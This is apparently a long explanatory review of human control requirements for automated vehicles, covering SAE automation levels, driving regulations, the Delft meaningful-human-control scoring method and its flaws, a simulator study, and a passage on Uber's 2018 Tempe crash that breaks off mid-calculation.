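# What road pilots of automated driving show about human control requirements

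## Automation levels, human roles and what the law asks of people

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches of a trip. The term covers private cars that hold their lane on a motorway, slow shuttles on fixed routes, and robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

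Companies usually bring automated vehicles onto public roads through a pilot, a time-limited trial run to learn from. Deployment, meaning regular service or sale to the public, comes later and without the special conditions of a trial. At both stages, legislators, regulators and ethicists have wanted a person to watch the vehicle, correct it or take over from it, or at least to answer for what it does. Any rule or principle of that kind is a human control requirement. Pilots provide much of the evidence on whether people can meet these requirements, because they put people in these roles for hours at a time and produce crash reports, switch logs and staffing records.

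### Who notices and who acts

The common vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (automation on any road a person could drive). The trials and services discussed here fall within Levels 2, 3 and 4. These levels differ in who must notice when something goes wrong and who must act.

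At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever the car is about to make a mistake. A warning may sound, but the driver cannot count on one, because the mistake may be that the system has not detected an obstacle.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions and most of the monitoring, so the driver may look away but must be ready to act. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a take-over request and the driver must resume driving. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows J3016, says the user must also respond to evident failures in the vehicle itself. ("DDT" is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving.) A Level 3 driver who is reading need not spot a stalled lorry ahead, but must react if the car lurches because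 part of the suspension has broken.

At Level 4 the system must detect when it cannot continue and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Nobody on board needs to know how to drive. The system operates this way only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for.

Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in whether the design relies on a person responding, but they can share some features. When SAE International announced the 2021 revision, it noted that a Level 3 system may have some automated fallback and that a Level 4 system may send alerts to people in the vehicle. So a Level 3 car may stop by itself if its driver sleeps through a request to take over, and a Level 4 car may chime to alert a passenger.

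*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews criticisms of the scheme. One limitation matters more than most for human control: a level describes what the maker designed a feature to do, regardless of who is in the car. A prototype robotaxi can be classed as Level 4 while its safety driver, an employee who watches the test vehicle and intervenes, does the Level 2 job for a whole shift. Anyone judging a control requirement therefore has to look at the job the person is doing.

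### Four jobs for a person

Four jobs recur: continuous supervisor, fallback driver, remote assistant, and accountable designer or operator.

An owner using driver assistance and a safety driver in a test car are both continuous supervisors. An attendant on an automated shuttle, a trained employee who can stop it or drive it by hand, does much the same work at lower speed. The supervisor has to see what is happening on the road and anticipate how the vehicle will respond. The hazard limits the time to act, and the supervisor uses some of that time waiting to see whether the system will react. Drivers who brake at every doubtful moment get no use from the automation, but if they habitually wait another half-second, they will sometimes brake too late. The supervisor must also know what the system handles badly and whether it is switched on. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated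 vehicles* (2025), a perspective article from Delft University of Technology, records the view of a workshop of 11 invited experts that some drivers do not know which mode their car is in.

A fallback driver has less to monitor than a supervising driver but must work out more of the situation when taking over. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a Level 3 feature for congested freeways that issues a takeover request when emergency crews are directing traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. The driver must notice the request, look up, find the crews, work out what they want and steer for the exit. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* says the driver gets at least a few seconds to respond. At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in three seconds. *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, instead ties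 the time to whatever activity the car permits, which is more sensible because someone absorbed in a film needs longer to respond than someone looking through the windscreen. British law will call this person the user-in-charge. BSI's *User-in-charge* defines the term as someone who is on board, holds a valid licence for the vehicle and can reach its controls.

Remote assistants respond to a vehicle's requests for help or suggest a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Someone who steers and brakes from a distance is a remote driver, a different job that places different demands on the data link. The assistant perceives only what the cameras and sensors transmit. *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparative glossary of legal and technical terms, lists interpreting human traffic control and communicating with first responders among the assistant's tasks. Assistants usually have more time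 to respond than drivers do because the vehicle can often wait, but a vehicle waiting in a live lane or in front of a fire engine is already an obstruction. Assistants need to know the vehicle's limits, local traffic practice and the procedure for an emergency scene. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published voluntary guidance on their training, assessment and refresher courses, and on interface design and operator well-being (AVSC, 2026).

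The designer or operator responsible for a vehicle may never see the road it is on. This person or company has to notice patterns, such as a type of junction where the cars brake late or a warning that owners ignore. They have hours to ground a fleet and months or years to redesign a system. They must know more than people in any other role, including the system's limits, how its users really behave and what happened in earlier incidents. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should stay in control of a system and responsible for it even when they do not operate it. Writers on the principle place much of their hope in this role. They ask for tracking, which means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant people's reasons, and tracing, which means that at least one person understands the system and recognises their own responsibility for it.

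### Why watching automation is hard

Psychologists knew that people make poor monitors long before there were automated cars. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer step round a plain dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to drivers, because a dial is much duller than a road. But a supervisor's shift in a car that drives well involves the same conditions that produced the decline, with long watching, rare signals and nothing to do in between.

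A person can be looking at the road and still have lost situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. People do this as a by-product of steering when they drive by hand, but have to do it on purpose when they only watch. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then let it fail. Those who had relied on full automation were slower to decide afterwards, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to the shift from active to passive processing of information.

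Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gave the classic account of how automation affects human operators in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators must also monitor the automatic system, a task on which people struggle to stay attentive, and their physical and mental skills fade without use. If the computer was installed because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

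Supervisors therefore get less practice as automation improves. In a hypothetical example, a driver who covers 12,000 km a year in a car that needs human help every 1,000 km would take over 12 times a year. If the car became a hundred times more reliable, the driver would take over about once every eight years, probably in unusual circumstances, since ordinary ones would no longer cause failures. The car would be safer on most days, but the driver would be less prepared to take over when needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

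Bainbridge's operators were professionals, and the remedies Bainbridge discussed (alarms, regular spells of manual control, simulator practice) suit a workplace. Private car owners don't routinely get any of them. Participants in the Delft workshop also worried about fading skills, and proposed continuous assessment of drivers and wider use of simulators. They agreed that expecting a Level 3 driver to intervene is unrealistic and potentially dangerous. This is the consensus of only 11 people, based on the same reasoning as Bainbridge's, and the trials can test it by measuring whether drivers really fail to intervene.

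### From the driver's duty to the manufacturer's

Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 adds that the driver must keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so as to exercise due care. The convention defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. It does not explicitly settle whether a company or a machine could be a driver, but *Automated Driving Roles* points out that its provisions strongly presuppose a human.

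Lawmakers have since loosened this duty in stages. A 2016 amendment allowed systems that assist the driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical and domestic rules is operating. The article leaves domestic law to decide who takes on the driver's other duties, and it does not make the system the driver.

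Vehicle approval rules also changed, though not all in the same direction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which do not have to meet the usual requirement to monitor the driver's availability. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs driver assistance, kept the driver responsible for control throughout. China followed in August 2026 with a mandatory national standard, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, on the Russian car site Motorpage. Manufacturers will have to explain the system's limits and the driver's role in the manual, on their websites and on the car's screen.

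| Year | Rule | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Vienna Convention, Articles 8 and 13 | A driver for every moving vehicle, able to control it at all times |
| 2016 | Vienna Convention, amended Article 8 | Still a driver; systems may assist if they meet UN vehicle rules or the driver can override them or switch them off |
| 2021 | UN Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | A driver who may stop watching the road but must resume on request |
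| 2022 | Vienna Convention, Article 34 bis | No human driver while a compliant automated system is driving |
| 2022 | European Commission Regulation 2022/1426 | Nobody ready to drive; staff on board or elsewhere may request or confirm limited manoeuvres |
| 2024 | UNECE Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | A driver who stays engaged and keeps responsibility |
| 2026 (not yet in force) | UN Regulation on automated driving systems | A fallback user inside the vehicle for some features and none for others; extensive duties for the manufacturer |
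| 2027 | China's GB 44721-2026 | At Level 3, an in-vehicle user who can take control; manufacturers must explain that role |

### The UN regulation and its status

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum held two votes, on matching sets of rules, because two treaties with different memberships govern vehicle standards. Under a 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

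The 1958 version of the rules, which headlines that June called "adopted", has passed a vote but is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) still labelled it a draft, Regulation No. 185, in a depositary notice issued on 30 July. It becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. As of early December 2026, no manufacturer can obtain an approval under it. The vote also established the 1998 version, known as a global technical regulation, but that version has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, each party next starts its own process to bring in all or part of the text, and gives written notice of the reasons if it finds that it cannot.

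Under the central standard, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the wording of the January draft summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

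The UN text divides automated driving features into two types, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who resumes control on request, while ADSF-2 features do not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready, and if no one responds, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the fallback user must sit correctly, be able to drive and have contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The fallback user must also be inside the vehicle, whereas J3016 allows for a remote one.

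It was unclear whether having a fallback user could justify a weaker emergency stop, or whether having none could justify relying more on stopping anywhere. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April, argued that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their design conditions. On that reading, the person adds to the machine's own fallback and never replaces it. This is a considerable retreat from the 1968 rules on human control. For an ADSF-2 feature, the rules do not depend on anyone's attention during the trip, and the remaining human control is the manufacturer's, before the vehicle is sold and while the fleet is in use.

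### In charge, in time, and to any purpose

People who argue about human control often conflate three questions: whether a person is legally in charge, whether that person can act in time, and whether acting would help.

Legislation determines who is legally in charge of an automated vehicle, but it doesn't improve anyone's view of the road. *Automated Driving Roles* shows that legislatures define the role very differently. In Swedish trials, the driver is whoever activated the system, from inside or outside the vehicle, until someone switches it off. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage. Florida and Texas make the engaged system itself the operator, though Texas generally issues traffic citations to the vehicle's owner or the company with the commercial authorisation. Germany and Britain have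 created roles for organisations and staff who oversee driverless vehicles.

A person supervising an automated car may have less than two seconds to prevent a collision. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking (7 metres per second squared). That leaves 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for the supervisor to see the pedestrian, realise that the system is not braking and press the pedal. Of two supervisors equally in charge of the car, one who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops short of the pedestrian, while one who looks up a second later and brakes after 2.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

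Whether intervening helps depends on what the person does and what the system would have done otherwise. The late braking in that example still reduces the impact speed by 11 km/h. But a startled driver who grabs the wheel may swerve out of a lane in which the car was already stopping, and a remote assistant with a narrow camera view may direct a vehicle into a scene it was right to avoid. A robotaxi passenger with a stop button may also be able to prevent a collision, despite having no legal duty to watch for one.

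The Delft article makes a related distinction between nominal liability, where a rule names the accountable party, and real responsibility. A rule can name a supervisor who had no realistic chance of preventing a crash. Punishing that person is unfair, and if nobody else had the knowledge and means to prevent the crash either, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

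## How meaningful human control is defined and scored

Traffic law has traditionally treated control as one person's power to steer a machine, as with the driver in the Vienna Convention. Many writers on autonomous weapons have described a military commander's control in much the same way. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a broader account of meaningful human control, a phrase from the weapons debate. On their account, people can control a machine that none of them is operating if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

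From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology tried to turn this account into something that vehicle designers and licensing authorities could use. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring the results together in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, where they call the account a control philosophy rather than an operational theory of control. The account gives criteria for judging how far someone is in control, but it does not say how much control a person must have before it is fair to hold them responsible.

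### Tracking and tracing

Tracking concerns the link between the vehicle's behaviour and people's reasons, which include momentary intentions, plans and moral values. The behaviour must be able to change when the reasons change, so a match on one occasion is not enough. A shuttle that drives at 15 km/h everywhere will pass a school at a speed that parents approve of, but it would pass at the same speed when the school is empty, so its speed does not track their concern for children. Tracking depends partly on what the vehicle would have done in other circumstances, and a driving log can provide evidence of this only if the circumstances varied.

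Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to appreciate what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues divide the first requirement into theoretical knowledge and practical skill. A test engineer who knows the range of every sensor but has never taken the wheel back in traffic has the knowledge without the skill. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, note that the person could be a driver, a designer or an employee in a back-up control centre.

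*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) treats both conditions as matters of degree. A car may respond well to its driver's wish to change lanes but badly to a police officer's hand signal. An owner may understand how the system behaves on motorways but not in roadworks.

### Whose reasons count

Drivers, designers, regulators and cyclists want different things from the same car. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders their reasons on a proximity scale. A driver's intention to move left now is at the proximal end, close in time and space to what the car does. Plans and general goals are further away, and a society's norms and values are at the distal end. The scale combines ideas from the philosophy of action with the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into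 strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational handling.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* that distal reasons affect a vehicle only through more proximal ones. In a hypothetical example, a society that values cyclists' lives adopts a minimum passing distance, a designer programs the car to keep that distance, and the car waits behind a cyclist its driver wants to overtake. The car then tracks society's reason rather than the driver's.

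The scale does not show whether that outcome was right. A driver in a hurry may want to run a stop sign, and most people would hope that the car stops anyway. Calvert and Mecacci point out that a society might give more freedom to drivers rushing to an emergency room than to those rushing to work. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think that society should decide which people and reasons are relevant, and that nobody should standardise this choice once and for all. Their position is defensible in ethics, but it means an engineer cannot measure tracking until somebody else has made the choice.

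Attempts to quantify tracking have stayed narrow. Calvert and Mecacci modelled an automated car overtaking a cyclist on an urban street, and the only reasons they considered were safety and timely arrival. They left out most of their own framework because describing even one element, society's values, would take extensive research. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, also apply tracking to routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist, where interests conflict and no option is clearly best. They argue that earlier ethical models focused too much on rare crash dilemmas.

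### Four kinds of responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004 as a problem with machines that learn. It is fair to blame people only for what they could predict and control, and a machine that changes its behaviour through experience is harder to predict and control. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term covers four different problems, and Calvert and colleagues define these problems in their 2024 chapter.

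The gap that Matthias described is a culpability gap, in which an automated system does harm and nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to make sense of their own actions and explain them to one another. For instance, a test car's supervisor may be unable to tell an injured cyclist why the car pulled out. A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation for a public agency's decision, such as a city letting a test fleet drive past a school. An active responsibility gap can exist before any harm occurs. It means that the people who design, supervise or use the system may not be aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

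A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A law that makes the manufacturer pay for every crash would settle compensation, but it would not make a tired supervisor more alert or help anyone explain the car's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object for this reason to proposals that rely only on explainable software or on new legal arrangements such as personhood for machines. The active responsibility gap is especially relevant to road pilots because researchers can look for it without waiting for a crash.

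Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is overstated. In their paper on truck platoons, Calvert and colleagues summarise the argument that society may accept these gaps if a technology brings large enough benefits, as it does when bridges and buildings collapse in ways nobody could predict or control. The comparison fits an unforeseeable software fault better than a supervisor's lapse of attention, because a company that relies on a human monitor can foresee that lapses will happen, even if it cannot predict when.

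### The evaluation cascade

The Delft team devised an evaluation cascade to score tracing. It is a table meant mainly for policy makers and engineers. An assessor scores each agent subjectively from 0 to 5 on four aspects: exertion of operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and awareness of moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect the assessor keeps only the best agent's score. The assessor then works down the table, comparing each best score with the result for the aspect above and carrying the lower number forward. The number that remains after the last aspect is the system's score. If s(p, a) is person p's score on aspect a, the whole procedure reduces to:

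final score = min over a of [ max over p of s(p, a) ]

The final score is the lowest of the four best scores. The order of the aspects affects the running results but not the final score.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores for a dual-mode car, which either a person or the automation can drive. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for awareness of responsibility, for an overall score of 2 out of 5. They conclude that designers face a serious challenge in building meaningful human control into vehicles. The score for awareness of responsibility is hard to interpret because it cannot exceed the running result, which understanding had already lowered to 2. The driver might have scored 5 on awareness of responsibility alone.

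The project also held a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, whose views suggest one reason for low marks on understanding. They thought nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars. Some doubted that training could teach people to supervise automation at all.

The dual-mode example does not quite follow the method's own rule that only human agents count, because the 2022 synthesis credits the 5 and the 4 to the car's automated control system. This may be loose wording, but a driverless car's score depends on which agents count. If only people count, nobody exerts operational control, so the first aspect scores 0 and every later result stays at 0, however well the designers understand the car and however seriously they take their responsibility. That contradicts the account's central idea that people can keep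 control without operating the machine. If the automation also counts, some agent is always driving, so the first aspect will nearly always score 5 and do little to distinguish one system from another.

The original source of the scoring is hard to trace. The synthesis credits the table to "Calvert et al., 2019", and the only paper under that name and year in its reference list is *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020). That paper applies tracking and tracing in prose to three crashes, including Uber's in Tempe, and argues that drivers had responsibilities they could not fulfil. A more likely source is *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which matches the credited lead author and date. It breaks the driving system into core components, suggests a way to operationalise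 meaningful human control and gives four application examples. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the cascade as growing out of such a list of components, but cites a 2024 work.

### A car with full marks and nobody to answer for it

A hypothetical case shows a more basic problem. A driver is fully engaged and accepts complete responsibility, but barely understands what the car's automation can do. The car's designer understands the automation thoroughly, but has little to do with the car once it is on the road and feels hardly any responsibility for what happens there.

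| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Best score | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness of responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The car scores 5 out of 5, although neither person scores above 1 on their weakest aspect. By the project's own definition it should score low, because tracing requires one person who both understands the system and recognises their responsibility for it. The driver accepts responsibility but doesn't understand the system, and the reverse is true of the designer. The driver also risks ending up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for events they could not control.

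The cascade can err only by rating a system too high. No individual can score higher on an aspect than the best score for that aspect, so the cascade never rates a system below its best all-round person and may rate it far above. Adding people can raise the result but cannot lower it, so a company could improve its score by listing more staff. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana's Delft doctoral thesis, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The cascade's result comes close to that statement for a car that no one person both understands and answers for.

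The Delft team would probably reply that control is spread across many people. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that several agents may be in control by meeting different criteria to different extents, and the designer's understanding can reach the driver through warnings, training or limits on where the system will switch on. They also describe the table as a compressed version that users can expand and refine. They might add that an assessor who kept the whole table would see the driver's score of 1 for understanding and the designer's score of 1 for awareness of responsibility, and ask about them.

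This reply works well for operational control and involvement, which people can share, but less well for understanding and responsibility, because the definition of tracing places both in the same person. If the designer's knowledge had reached the driver, the driver would score above 1 for understanding.

The arithmetic would match the definition if the assessor took the lower of each person's two scores, for understanding and responsibility, and then picked the person with the highest result. In the constructed case, both people would get 1, so the car would score 1. If the designer's awareness of responsibility rose to 5, the car would score 5 again. That fits the definition, because one person would now meet both parts of tracing, but the driver would still barely understand the automation. A car can therefore get a good tracing score because somebody is fit to answer for it, even if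 the driver would not know when to brake.

### What drivers feel and what they do

The cascade depends on an assessor's judgement. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), George, Suryana and colleagues took measurements from drivers instead. They recruited 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at Delft, and put them in a fixed-base simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

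Each participant drove the same 1.4 km of rural road nine times, once manually and eight times with automation. The car travelled at 50 km/h and the other traffic at 40, so participants had to overtake repeatedly while watching for oncoming vehicles. They could steer but could not control the speed. In every automated drive, the car failed without warning to account for a motorcyclist and would collide unless the driver intervened.

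The experiment compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. Under traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes harder than a small threshold, which gives the driver full authority. The automation gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second. After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered, for example, whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

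Four of the eight predictions about how behaviour would differ between the modes held. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, applied a lower maximum force, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist and intervened more often. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations. But the researchers detected a driver's reaction from the onset of opposing forces in one mode and from the switch of authority in the other, so part of the difference may come from the measurement. They also counted interventions differently in the two modes.

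The links between behaviour and perception were much weaker. George and colleagues tested 15 predictions, such as that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, and confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Contrary to the prediction about reaction time, slower drivers reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). With 15 tests, some results could look significant by chance, and a strict correction would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.003. The steering conflict result meets that stricter threshold, but the reaction time result does not. The sample of 24 may also have been too small to reveal weaker links.

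If the reaction-time result is real, George and colleagues suggest that it arises because a late reaction needs a bigger correction, and a big correction feels more like being in control. Another possible explanation is complacency, since drivers who feel in control may relax and respond late. They point out that this does not fit the comparison between modes, because drivers under shared control tended both to feel more in control and to react sooner. Under either explanation, a questionnaire about control is a poor substitute for measuring it.

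The ratings for understanding also need care, because some drivers felt that the simulated car understood them even though it followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. A car can therefore seem to track its driver's reasons without responding to them. Ratings for responsibility were fairly high in both modes, and George and colleagues infer that drivers accepted responsibility because they had been told about it beforehand, even where the system may have limited their ability to fulfil it. A company could probably get a 5 for awareness of responsibility as easily, by showing a clear notice on the screen.

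The conditions were also unusually favourable for a supervisor. Participants drove for about 14 minutes in total, well under the half-hour after which Mackworth's volunteers began to miss more signals. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and it went wrong on every automated drive. Because the participants were alert and expecting trouble, we can learn little from the study about an owner who has commuted for more than two years without incident.

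### What a pilot would have to record

The Delft team applied its framework mostly in desk research and simulations, so the project produced very little road data to use with it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from real-world pilots and field tests was limited, and that the pandemic restricted their simulator work. A planned large study of personality and take-over requests shrank to two experiments with one participant each.

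Crash reports and switch logs would supply only part of the missing information, because they contain a good deal about operational control but almost nothing about what people understood. To score both conditions, a pilot would need records roughly like these.

| Condition or aspect | What the pilot would record |
|---|---|
| Tracking | A list, drawn up in advance, of whose reasons count and which take priority; the car's behaviour in similar situations where one relevant fact differs, such as a cyclist with and without oncoming traffic |
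| Operational control | Time-stamped steering, braking and acceleration, with the person or system responsible for each; every disengagement and who started it |
| Involvement | Who was on duty, on board or elsewhere; where they were looking; how many vehicles they were watching; how soon they could have acted |
| Understanding | Training and test results; people's predictions of what the car would do next, for comparison with what it did; the quality of their interventions |
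| Awareness of responsibility | What each person was told and agreed to; each person's own description of their duties, before and after incidents; whether they had the authority to stop the vehicle or the trial |

Safety drivers' predictions about the car's behaviour would be a particularly useful addition. If a driver says that the car will yield at a junction and it does not, the mistake is evidence of how well the driver understands the car, even if nothing dangerous happens. Conduct is easier to record but can mislead, because a driver can stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel without knowing what the car handles badly. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), which analyses interviews with Tesla users, divides tracing into knowledge, capability and moral awareness, and counts both of these behaviours as knowledge.

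George and colleagues recommend measuring around single events, such as a badly timed return to the lane, because they found hints that drivers judge automation by such moments. An average over a whole shift could hide a supervisor's brief misunderstanding of what the car was about to do.

All the records about one person need a common identifier, so that an assessor can check whether anyone has both understanding and responsibility. The records need to cover designers and managers as well as drivers. The useful evidence about designers and managers would be a dated list of the system's known limitations and the names of those who learned of them and of whoever had the power to take the fleet off the road.

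## The paid safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid safety driver, was alone in the car. Uber's test cars in Arizona recorded what their sensors detected, and onboard cameras filmed the safety drivers.

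The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90, which had been driving itself on a mapped test route for 19 minutes when it crashed. The safety driver, Vasquez, had to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

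Sources disagree about the car's automation level. The NTSB put the intended level at 4, Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls the car Level 3, and Calvert and colleagues treat it as Level 2. Vasquez had the job of a Level 2 driver, whichever label is right.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
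|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
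| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed | Looking down |
| About 1 | 69 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
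| 0.02 | 63 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | 60 | Off | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane, treated unknown objects as stationary, and did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software registered a series of new objects that were either stationary or moving parallel to the car.

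By the time the software placed the pedestrian in the car's path, avoiding her required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such emergencies, the system delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to rule out a false alarm or for the safety driver to take over. It gave no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber therefore relied most on the safety driver in these emergencies, when the system delayed or limited its own braking.

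Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet. The tablet logged no input at the time, and records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

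About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took the controls three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

### How long an attentive driver had

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

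20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) = 30 + 28.6 ≈ 59 metres

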